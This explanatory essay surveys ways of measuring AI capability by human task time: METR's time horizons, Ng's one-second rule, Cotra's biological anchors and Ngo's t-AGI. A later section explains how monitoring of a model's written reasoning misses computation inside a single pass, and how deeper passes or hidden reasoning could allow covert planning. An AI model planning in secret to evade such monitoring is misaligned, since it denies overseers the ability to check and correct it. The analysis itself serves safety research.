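# Human thinking time as a yardstick for AI capability and what it leaves out

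## What it means to measure a task in human time

Human completion time is how long a person with the relevant skills takes to finish a task. Since at least 2016, people who study artificial intelligence have used it to measure what AI models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT) can do. For example, a competent programmer takes about 15 minutes to write a function that sorts customers by the date of their last order, and two days to find out why a payment system loses one order in ten thousand. By this measure, a model that can only write the function ranks below one that can also find the fault.

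This ranking assumes that whatever can do the longer job can also do the shorter one. That is nearly always true of programmers but may not be true of AI models, and a model that found the payment fault but botched the function would have no clear place in the ranking. Some such reversals will occur among hundreds of tasks, so researchers use probabilities. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model is statistically estimated to complete with a given probability, which is 50% unless otherwise stated. A model with a time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, popularized the term with its 2025 task-length benchmark.

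A large amount of work does not always count as one long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand mathematics problems that take an hour each. This is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one problem and finish in an hour. Fixing the payment fault is different because each repair may expose another problem, which makes sense only to someone who remembers what the earlier repairs changed.

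### Why hours and not test scores

Researchers usually measure AI with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by the share a model gets right. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast episode recorded in September 2025, Rein, a METR researcher, described how benchmarks stop being useful. Models do badly at first, then developers improve them until the scores reach 100%, or whatever lower ceiling the errors in the benchmark allow. After that, the scores no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, so someone writes a harder benchmark and the cycle starts again. The result is a series of short curves with no common axis, and anyone comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 has to judge intuitively how much harder the later tests were.

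Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, also object that the makers of some well-known benchmarks removed questions that the best models of the day could answer. A low score on such a test reflects how the questions were selected as well as the model's ability, so it is a poor basis for comparing models with people.

Measuring tasks in hours avoids some of this. One scale can cover both a three-second question (which of these four files is a shell script?) and an eight-hour job (rewriting a trading simulator to run thirty times faster), two tasks that Kwa and colleagues used. Hours are also easier to interpret than a benchmark score of 62%, because anyone who has had a job has some idea of what an hour's or a week's work is.

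One could also measure a task's difficulty by asking people to rate it from one to ten, counting the years of education it needs, or recording how many people fail at it. Rein objected that these mostly track expertise, which ordinary benchmarks already covered well. By 2025 models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet they still struggled with errands not much harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted a measure that left expertise out and came closer to the number of steps a task takes, or to what he loosely called agency. He admitted that nobody had found a good way to count steps, so human time is partly a stand-in for them.

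### The human's time, the AI's time and time unattended

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, takes on the payment fault. The human completion time is 16 hours, or two working days. The agent might finish in 90 minutes. Its owner might also require it to stop for permission every ten minutes, so it would never run unattended for longer than that. Of these three figures, only the 16 hours is used to calculate a time horizon.

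People often misread a time horizon of several hours as a claim that the model can work alone for that long. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limits by a main author on the 2025 paper, begins by explaining that the time horizon is the amount of serial human labor a model can replace at a 50% success rate. The model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, largely because it takes fewer actions, according to METR. It often writes a program in one go where a person would build it up in pieces, and it has less to look up.

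How long an AI runs without supervision is a separate quantity, and by itself it is weak evidence of ability, since a program stuck in a loop can run unattended for a month. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the company's coding agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. That time falls when a more capable model finishes sooner and rises when users set more ambitious tasks. Anthropic warned that its figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because METR's describe how hard a task is for a person and Anthropic's describe how customers and a product interact.

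Some interpretations of the METR chart are far more mistaken. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described enthusiasts who took it as proof that machines would soon match skilled people at most things, worriers who took it as a sign of the apocalypse, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

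### Thinking time and elapsed time

Thinking time is the part of human completion time that a person spends reasoning, as opposed to typing, moving or waiting. Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish, including all the waiting. The programmer with the payment fault may work for 16 hours, 10 of them thinking and 6 watching slow tests run, but not finish until the following week because the bank takes four days to send its records.

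The difference matters because faster reasoning shortens only the thinking time. If a machine reasons 100 times as fast as the programmer but the tests take as long as before, the 10 hours of thinking shrink to 6 minutes and the 6 hours of testing stay the same. The job then takes a little over 6 hours instead of 16, a speed-up of about 2.6. If the machine also has to wait four days for the bank, the speed-up in elapsed time is even smaller.

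METR counts working hours, so Kwa and colleagues treat a month as about 167 hours rather than the roughly 730 in a calendar month. But they did not time thinking separately from everything else people did during a task. They watched recordings of 50 attempts by baseliners, the people METR pays to do benchmark tasks so it can time them. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit the answer took a quarter to three quarters of the time. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. So only three or four minutes of a ten-minute task may go to the part its author meant to be difficult.

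### Whose hours

Rein estimated that an experienced data scientist would take a few minutes to write a small script that tidies a table of a hundred rows, and that someone more junior would take 15 to 30. Rein's rule was to time the sort of person who would ordinarily do the task, because random people don't do this kind of work.

Even among experts, the time a task takes depends on context, which Kwa and colleagues define as what experienced employees know about a project that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. This includes which part of the code tends to break, what went wrong last time, and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. One example was a real fault in their own software, a program that crashed when it tried to save a chart. A maintainer of the code fixed it in 5 minutes, while a skilled contractor who was new to the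 project took 81 minutes. Both repairs got full marks. If this were the hardest task a model could complete, an observer could correctly put the model's limit at either 5 or 81 minutes, which differ by a factor of about 16, or four doublings.

METR chose to base its task times on low-context workers, such as new hires or freelancers. The choice is defensible because the model also starts without context on the project. But an "eight-hour task" then means eight hours for someone new to the project, and an experienced team member might finish it much faster.

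The method of averaging also matters, though less. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the ordinary average is two and a half hours. The geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times, is two hours. METR uses the geometric mean so that a few very slow people don't dominate the result, and estimates that switching to the ordinary average would make a difference of about 25%. METR also averages only over people who succeed, so it leaves out someone who gives up after six hours, whether they found the task too hard or got bored.

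Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a worry about timing only people who can do a task. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes most people a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for those who know how. The equation is in some obvious sense harder, but the times don't reflect that. Rein accepted the point and said that leaving expertise out was intentional. This is defensible as long as AI can acquire background knowledge easily, which is often true of models trained on most of the internet. But that is an assumption about AI, and it can't be confirmed by measuring how long people take.

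### What a yardstick would have to do

Human time would have to meet four requirements to serve as a measure of AI capability, and it could meet some but not others.

To work as a yardstick, human time would have to put tasks in the right order, so that what takes people longer is harder for AI, at least on average. Rein gave a counterexample. Around 1940, offices employed people to do arithmetic by hand, and multiplying ten-digit numbers was slow, costly work. Anyone who ranked tasks by human time would have expected this one to be very hard for machines, but they mastered it almost at once. Filan compared the problem with the early history of the thermometer. To mark a scale, its makers needed something that was always at the same temperature, but they needed a thermometer to know whether anything was. One proposal was the hottest day of summer. Similarly, the only independent check on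 whether human time tracks difficulty for AI is how often AI succeeds, and that depends on which tasks somebody chose to include.

The yardstick's steps would also have to mean the same thing along its whole length. Since the scale runs from seconds to weeks, people measure steps in multiples, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a factor of ten, and so is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If those two steps are equally hard for AI developers to achieve, then a steady rate of doubling is a steady rate of progress. If a 30-minute task is hardly harder for AI than a 3-minute one, models will seem to advance quickly over that range without having improved much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treats human time as convertible into difficulty for AI by a function whose shape should be estimated from data. METR's original method assumes that this function is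 a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

A good yardstick would also carry over between kinds of work. Hours can measure coding, preparing a tax return or fitting a kitchen, but METR tells readers not to conclude that a model with a two-hour time horizon can do two hours of every kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Finally, the benchmark would have to cover the abilities that matter for risk. Rein said METR's main worry is that AI systems will take over most of the work of improving AI, and that progress will then be too fast for anyone to check whether the systems are safe. Filan replied that if this process needs five abilities, a world where AI has four of them is very different from one where it has all five. A benchmark could measure those four precisely without showing how close AI is to the fifth. Safety timelines,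 which are forecasts of when AI will be capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, have the same gap if they rely on such a benchmark.

### Conjecture, intervention and judgment

What might the fifth ability be? There are three main candidates, and they overlap.

Conjecture is forming a new idea, hypothesis or question that the task statement doesn't supply. Suppose a family's water bill doubles every August, when they are away, and nothing on the bill explains why. Then someone realises that the neighbour who feeds the cat might also be watering the garden, and one phone call settles the question. It is hard to say how long this task takes, because the call takes a minute but the idea may come in ten seconds or never.

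Problems that need a rare idea sometimes take people a long time and so rank high on a scale of human time, but they can rank too low when the average counts only successes. If one person in ten has the idea within an hour and the other nine never have it, the task counts as a one-hour task. Kwa and colleagues note that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially if some of the tasks require guessing.

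Intervention means acting on a system and watching the result to answer a question that observation and reasoning alone cannot settle. For example, a houseplant's leaves droop when it gets too much water and also when it gets too little. If the soil gives no clue, the owner has to change the watering and wait. This takes perhaps five minutes of labor and two weeks of elapsed time, and a cleverer owner would wait just as long. METR's 2025 tasks include a small version of this problem, in which the solver has to work out a hidden mathematical function and is penalized for every probe.

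A task needs judgment when only informed people can assess the result, or when its quality shows only later. A verifiable task is the opposite, because a computer can score the result automatically and soon. The writer Benjamin Todd uses the example of getting a shelf put up. Somebody has to decide where it should go, pick a design that suits the room, hire a contractor, agree on a price and check the work. Few of these steps take long, and no program could mark most of them right or wrong. The equivalent in research is choosing what to work on next. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this as a case where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

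A program scored every task in METR's 2025 suite, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this format tends to reduce the need for sensible value judgments. Rein said on the AXRP podcast that a colleague would not call any of the tasks messy, partly because each one came with a scoring rule and a statement of what to do. In most jobs, much of the difficulty lies in finding out what to do, and the time measured on a task with full instructions leaves that part out.

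## Andrew Ng's one-second rule and what a network can do in one pass

In 2016 Andrew Ng ran the AI group of about 1,200 people at the Chinese internet company Baidu, and executives kept asking him what AI could do for them. He answered with a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, an article for the *Harvard Business Review* (Ng, 2016). He wrote that companies could "probably" use AI to automate any mental work that takes an ordinary person under a second of thought, if not immediately then "in the near future".

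The rule summarized one technique, supervised learning. According to Ng, almost all recent progress came from systems that take an input, A, and quickly produce a simple response, B. Engineers build these systems by showing a program many examples of A paired with the right B until it gives the right B for new cases. For a photo tagger, A is a picture and B is whether it shows people, and training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of labeled pictures. A speech recognizer needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. One-second judgments suit this method because little happens between the question and the answer, and because people make so many of them that examples are easy to collect.

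Ng's examples were checking security video for suspicious behavior, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. He warned managers that such judgments are usually part of a longer process. A guard who notices someone climbing a fence also has to decide whom to call, and software that only detects the climber doesn't make that decision. He also told managers to guard their data more than their software, since a good rival team could copy most software within a year or two but would struggle to get the same data. Two months later, in an interview reported in *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones* (Lashinsky, 2017), Ng repeated the rule and gave image recognition as an example of something computers already did better than people. He thought they were a very long way from being able to conduct an entertaining interview on stage.

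### A hundred steps in a second

Ng didn't explain why quick tasks should be the easy ones. An explanation had existed since 1982, when the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out how little time the brain has for a fast response. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), Feldman noted that people react in a few hundred milliseconds over a wide range of tasks, which is about 100 times as long as a single neuron takes to switch. The brain therefore gets from seeing to responding in about 100 sequential steps. Millions of neurons can work at once within each step, but none can use a result that another neuron hasn't produced yet.

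The psychologist David Rumelhart used the same limit to argue that the brain must work very differently from an ordinary computer. In *The Architecture of Mind*, he observed that computer components are about a million times faster than neurons, so a computer can get through a long list of instructions one at a time. A brain that understands a sentence in a second has to do most of the work in parallel. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Chater and Oaksford quote, replied that the limit rules out only an "absurd" idea of how the brain implements its cognitive architecture. It restricts how many steps the neurons take but leaves open what rules they are carrying out.

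Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, used this constraint on brains to predict what artificial neural networks could do. These networks consist of layers of simple units, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before, so one layer is one parallel step. If a person can recognize a face in a few steps, a network with a few layers should be able to do it too. In an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever called this an old argument that he had seen in a paper from the early 1980s. He took it to mean that 10 or 15 layers would basically solve vision. That belief led him to work with Alex Krizhevsky on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

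The number of layers comes from a short calculation. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and a person can recognize a simple object in a tenth of a second, which leaves time for 10 firings in a row, each corresponding to one layer. Sutskever presented this argument again in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Ng's full second allows 100 firings. Microsoft researchers had trained an image network with 152 layers by the end of 2015, so by this count networks already had enough layers for a second of human thought when Ng wrote his article.

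The calculation assumes that a layer of artificial neurons is equivalent to a layer of real ones, which may be badly wrong. A contributor to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the assumption extremely dubious. If it took five layers to imitate one real neuron, a network would need 50 layers to match what a person does in a tenth of a second, and 500 to match Ng's full second. The argument would still show that some network of moderate depth is enough, but it couldn't be used to tell which tasks were within reach in a given year.

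It also shows only that a suitable network exists. Sutskever distinguished between whether a network can represent a good solution and whether anyone has the data to train it. Human thinking time leaves out expertise, so when a nurse sees at a glance that a patient is getting worse, it counts the second of thought but not the years of practice behind it. Ng's remarks about data therefore matter as much as the rule itself.

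### How the rule fared

Automated systems soon fell short in public on two of Ng's three examples. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Most drivers would recognize a pedestrian in a fraction of a second, at least in decent light. As for abusive posts, Facebook announced in May 2017 that it would add 3,000 people to the 4,500 already reviewing reported content.

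Failures in language did less harm but were harder to explain away. Anyone who reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" knows within a second or two that "it" means the trophy. A contest in 2016 tested programs on questions of this kind, and the best entry got 58% right, when guessing would have got nearly half. Answering the trophy question requires knowing something about trophies and suitcases, and nobody had a large set of labeled examples that covered such knowledge.

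None of this refutes Ng, because he wrote "probably" and "in the near future". Language models reached about 90% on such questions in 2019, and Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. But those two hedges make the rule hard to refute, and a manager who bought a system in 2017 would have wanted to know whether the near future meant one year or five. The rule also leaves out reliability. A system that makes 99 of every 100 braking decisions correctly has automated most of those judgments but is still unfit to drive.

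Ng's rule gives a sufficient condition for automation. Some people read it as a boundary, but Ng never wrote that AI would fail at tasks that take people longer than a second, so the rule is consistent with AI's success at Go. In March 2016, eight months before Ng's article, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Each player had two hours of thinking time per game, plus overtime, and Lee spent minutes on some moves.

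AlphaGo's design supports the reasoning behind the rule. One part, a 13-layer network, proposed moves for a position in a single pass, much as a strong player sees candidate moves at a glance. In 57% of cases, it picked the move a human expert had played. The rest of the program searched the positions that could follow the promising moves. So AlphaGo replaced minutes of human thought with many quick judgments and a procedure for combining them. This was possible because Go has exact rules and a computer can play out a continuation without human input, conditions that few of a manager's problems meet.

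Sutskever made a similar distinction in his 2024 talk, transcribed in part in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*. He said that deep learning had mostly been copying intuition, which he equated with what the brain does in a tenth of a second. Reasoning, he said, was different and would make AI systems less predictable.

### Counting the steps in one pass

Language models such as ChatGPT have the same division between quick judgment and longer procedure. In a single pass, a model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A model that has to answer at once has only one pass to work out the answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, it can use the result of one pass in the next and so carry out far more steps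 in sequence than its layers allow in one pass.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind made this limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out between one readable output and the next. To count the steps, they break the network's arithmetic into operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers then takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

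The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to replace any negative result with zero. The second takes four steps because it also has to add four numbers, which takes two. The output multiplies and adds, which takes three steps, so the whole network has a depth of at most 9.

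By the same method, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters (the numbers set by training), but its maximum depth is only 2.6 times as great. Most of the extra parameters add computation to each step.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a rough formula for the number of serial steps a standard model can take in one pass. For a model with 100 layers, 8,192 numbers passed between layers for each token, and a text of about 131,000 tokens, the formula gives 86 steps per layer, or 8,600 in all. Redwood found no openly available reasoning model above 17,000 steps, and little growth in depth over recent years. Developers have instead gained serial steps by having models write more.

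This allows a test of the hundred-step argument in reverse. Passes have hardly grown deeper, so if human thinking time were a good guide to how many serial steps a task needs, the tasks that models can do in a single pass should hardly have grown longer in human time.

### Minutes of human work without written reasoning

The tasks a network can do in one pass have grown much longer. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, published measurements of how well language models solve competition mathematics problems when they must answer immediately. The problems were fairly easy by competition standards. Greenblatt fitted a time horizon to the results, using the method METR had introduced for software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, had a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every nine months across successive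 leading models.

Greenblatt got the human times in this study by asking Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, to estimate how long each problem would take a median participant in the AIME, an invitational exam for strong American high-school students. If its estimates were all twice too long, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes and the doubling time would stay the same. If it overestimated mainly the harder problems, the trend would be wrong too. He also found that some models did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times, and he counted the better score. Repetition lets a model do more work in parallel but doesn't add layers to the network.

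Even 1.75 minutes is about a hundred times Ng's second. At 100 firings a second, a person has time for 21,000 neural steps in a row in 3.5 minutes, while a typical large model has on the order of 100 layers. The model is very unlikely to compress the student's whole train of thought into one pass, and probably solves the problem differently. Some work that people do step by step can be done in parallel. A student multiplies two long numbers digit by digit, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that circuits can multiply in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the numbers' length. A model that has seen many competition problems may also recognize a type of problem that the student has to work out.

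So the hundred-step argument supports Ng's rule in only one direction. A quick human answer is evidence that a shallow network could give it too, but a slow one may reflect only how people happen to work. Some tasks seem to need many steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning when each action has uncertain effects on what comes next. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve such problems in general, regardless of training. Serial depth is a real limit, as Sutskever thought, but human thinking time is a poor guide to which tasks it affects.

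For the same reason, Greenblatt's figure doesn't apply to other kinds of work. With written reasoning and tools, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. The two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of what the model could do clearly depended on steps it wrote down.

Ng had been advising businesses on what to automate, while Greenblatt was measuring a risk. Developers watch for misbehavior partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but they can't read what happens within a single pass. A model that can do only one second's worth of human thinking in a pass has little ability to plan in secret. At Greenblatt's rate of doubling, the 3.5 minutes would grow to about nine minutes by December 2026, though only for mathematics of this kind.

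The fixed stack of layers is also a design choice that developers could drop. Redwood Research describes designs in which a model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. A thousand such steps in the 100-layer model above would allow a hidden chain of 8.6 million operations. OpenAI's Astra model is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the company's earlier models. Redwood thinks greater depth may contribute, though the cause is unclear.

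## Horizon length and t-AGI as forecasting variables

Managers could use Ng's rule to choose which tasks to try automating, but not to calculate when AI would manage the longer ones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, included a length of time in such a calculation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The anchors are biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, that she used to estimate how much computation the training would take.

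### The length of the feedback loop

Cotra's variable is horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), contrasted playing a slot machine, where the result comes within a second, with starting a company, where it might take ten years.

Cotra measured horizon length in subjective seconds. *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in a second. For text, that is three or four words. A fast computer can get through thousands of subjective seconds in one real second.

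Horizon length is the time it takes to find out whether an action was a good one, whereas the time horizon that METR measures is based on how long tasks take people. Someone may choose a mortgage in an afternoon and learn only years later whether it was a good choice, so a short task can have a long horizon length. Translating a contract may take a week, but its horizon length is short because an editor can mark each sentence as soon as it is written.

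The formula for training a model is:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier research on how much data models need. K × P^α is the number of data points, and each data point is one full horizon of experience.

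Cotra's worked example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per subjective second. She set K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, and chose a horizon of one hour because a person needs hours of play to get good at a new game. The formula implies that the model would need about 65 billion hours of play, or 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $200 million in 2020. The cost would be about $65,000 if one second of play were enough to judge the model, and about $2 trillion if it took a year.

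Model size also affects total computation, but less directly. With α at 0.8, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of data points by 1.74. A model twice as large also performs about twice as many operations per second, so total computation rises by a factor of about 3.5.

### What the choice did to the date

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters and use 10^16 operations per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so she split that span into three ranges and gave each a weight in the final forecast.

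| Horizon length | Middle value | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

The remaining 35% went to other ways of estimating the computation, such as counting the operations all animal brains performed during evolution, and to the chance that every estimate was too low.

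Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was less useful than a person in almost any job. Evolution probably selected for efficient learning over many generations, each lasting months or years. Developers might therefore have to watch a model for a similar length of subjective time to find out whether it had become a better learner.

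Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2052. Alexander reran the model with several inputs of his own, most of them more pessimistic. Four of the six anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070, but the long-horizon anchor, which assumes that training needs year-long feedback, gave only a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

The number of years a longer horizon adds to the forecast also depends on how fast computation grows. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. The long-horizon median is ten million times the short-horizon median. Effective computation would take about 12.6 years to grow by that factor at the slower rate and just under seven at the faster rate, if growth never slows.

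Alexander concluded that the choice of horizon had mattered little. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. This holds for Cotra's weighted average, but much less for anyone who put most of their weight on the long horizon.

### Training that avoids the wait

The formula assumes that if feedback on a task takes a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much experience. Cotra listed several ways to avoid this increase. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth without waiting for a dental checkup. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, though by Cotra's figures a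 game lasts about 20 minutes. Its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. She thought such methods were more likely to shorten horizons to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

Developers of language models made a lot of progress with these methods much sooner. They do most of the training by having the model predict the next token, which gives it feedback after every token. Then they train it on whole answers or tasks graded by people or programs. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, concluded that applying the formula directly to a long task overestimates the computation needed, because the model can do most of its learning on shorter tasks. People probably learn long tasks this way too. For example, someone learning to run a company finds out within a day that a customer is angry.

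How much this saves depends on how much long-horizon training is necessary. Suppose most lessons take a second and a few take a year. If one lesson in a million takes a year, the average is about 33 seconds, which falls in Cotra's short range. If one in a hundred does, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra gave 1% and 10% as examples of a "non-trivial" share, and she ended up very uncertain whether long lessons would account for most of the training compute.

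The formula may still describe direct training, where a model learns a long task only by attempting it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In a toy task made from images of handwritten digits, a longer horizon mostly changed the constant rather than the exponent in the relationship between computation and the best model size. This fits a formula in which H is a multiplier.

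Later evidence casts doubt on the idea that one law fits every task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that such laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. One difficulty is that the model's behavior determines what data it sees next, so the data change as it improves.

Models can also become capable of longer tasks without a longer feedback loop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each time training computation rose by a given factor, the time horizon rose by a roughly constant factor. Models within a family are trained in much the same way, so longer feedback loops probably don't explain the larger models' longer time horizons.

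Cotra's framework is still useful despite these problems, because anyone can change the horizon length used as an input. A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing her report, compared it to a climate model and wanted every forecaster to start from it, but argued for much lower computation requirements.

### AGI with a time limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds, and forecasters often ask what year it will arrive. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought this single threshold became less useful as AI got closer to it, and replaced it with a scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). To count as a t-AGI, a system has to outperform the majority of human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time t per task. The time limit applies only to the experts.

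A one-second AGI has to recognize objects in pictures and know what happens when someone pushes a string. A one-minute AGI has to answer questions about a short text, look up facts and blur an image in Photoshop. A one-hour AGI has to take exams, write short articles, diagnose patients and give legal opinions, and a one-day AGI also has to negotiate business deals and develop new apps. Ngo's examples for one month include founding a startup and making scientific discoveries. He expected a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because he thought teams could almost always split longer projects into parts that don't need the full context.

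Ngo extended t-AGI to describe AI that outperforms organizations. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically used "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year. One commenter pointed out that eight billion people can't collaborate on a task, so nobody could run the comparison. Even for an ordinary t, Ngo's scale is harder to apply than METR's, because someone has to decide which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks". A system might match experts given a day on some tasks and experts given a second on others.

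Ngo expected AI to master short tasks first, mainly because staying coherent over time is hard. People still struggle with it, even though he assumed evolution had selected strongly for it. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Long tasks also take more real time to practice, so developers collect fewer examples, and he cited Cotra's report for the claim that such tasks need much more computation. That last reason is weaker if models can learn mostly from short tasks.

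One commenter doubted the argument from evolution, asking whether our ancestors ever needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another replied that they had to plan months ahead to decide where to live and hunt. But writing an operating system may require different abilities, which people have had perhaps 50,000 years of abstract thinking to evolve.

### What Ngo predicted

In May 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. On METR's software tasks, the best model reached a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, very close to when Ngo had expected one-hour AGI. But a 50% success rate on software tasks is much easier to achieve than beating most experts at most things, including therapy and legal advice, so the METR result supports his estimate of the pace more than it shows that one-hour AGI had arrived.

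Ngo also listed things he thought, with more than 50% confidence, neural networks would do by the end of 2025. He correctly predicted that they would design, code and distribute whole apps on their own. He was wrong that they would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, since models in 2025 still struggled with simple errands. They also could not make the coherent five-minute films he predicted, unless people joined short clips together. He expected the best humans to remain better at writing novels, pursuing a plan over several days and producing scientific breakthroughs. This was true at the end of 2025, though AI caught up quickly in mathematics afterwards.

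Ngo's correct and incorrect predictions don't divide neatly by task length. AI could develop an app, which he lists as a one-day task, before it could reliably do ten minutes of office work. Ngo had claimed only that AI would become able to do tasks of the same length closer together in time than people would otherwise expect, not all at once.

### Ed Witten's one second

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected in the comments that a second of thought can depend on decades of learning. Ed Witten, a leading string theorist, could give snap answers to questions far beyond any AI of the time. A chess grandmaster with one second per position could beat GPT-4, which nobody had trained specially for chess. Both are one-second tasks by Ngo's definition. Byrnes suggested comparing AI with a human who starts out knowing only what appears many times on the internet.

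Ngo replied that such questions were cherry-picked. If an expert has spent a month on a particular problem, the fair comparison is with an AI that does the same month's work, and that requires a one-month AGI. He also thought GPT-4 would know things about the expert's broader subject that the expert didn't.

Byrnes then proposed asking Witten for a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and having Witten answer it himself. Ngo said an AI could do the same by posing a mathematics problem that no human could solve in a second. Byrnes called the one-second limit cheating, since GPT-4 probably couldn't answer Witten's question in a thousand years. Ngo replied that the whole point of the framework was to limit only the human's time.

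Byrnes's objection is a more serious problem for the scale than Ngo allowed. The definition covers only most tasks, so a few questions for Witten can't change a system's t. But most experts have questions like his, about their own patients, machines or clients, and whoever picks the tasks decides how many to include.

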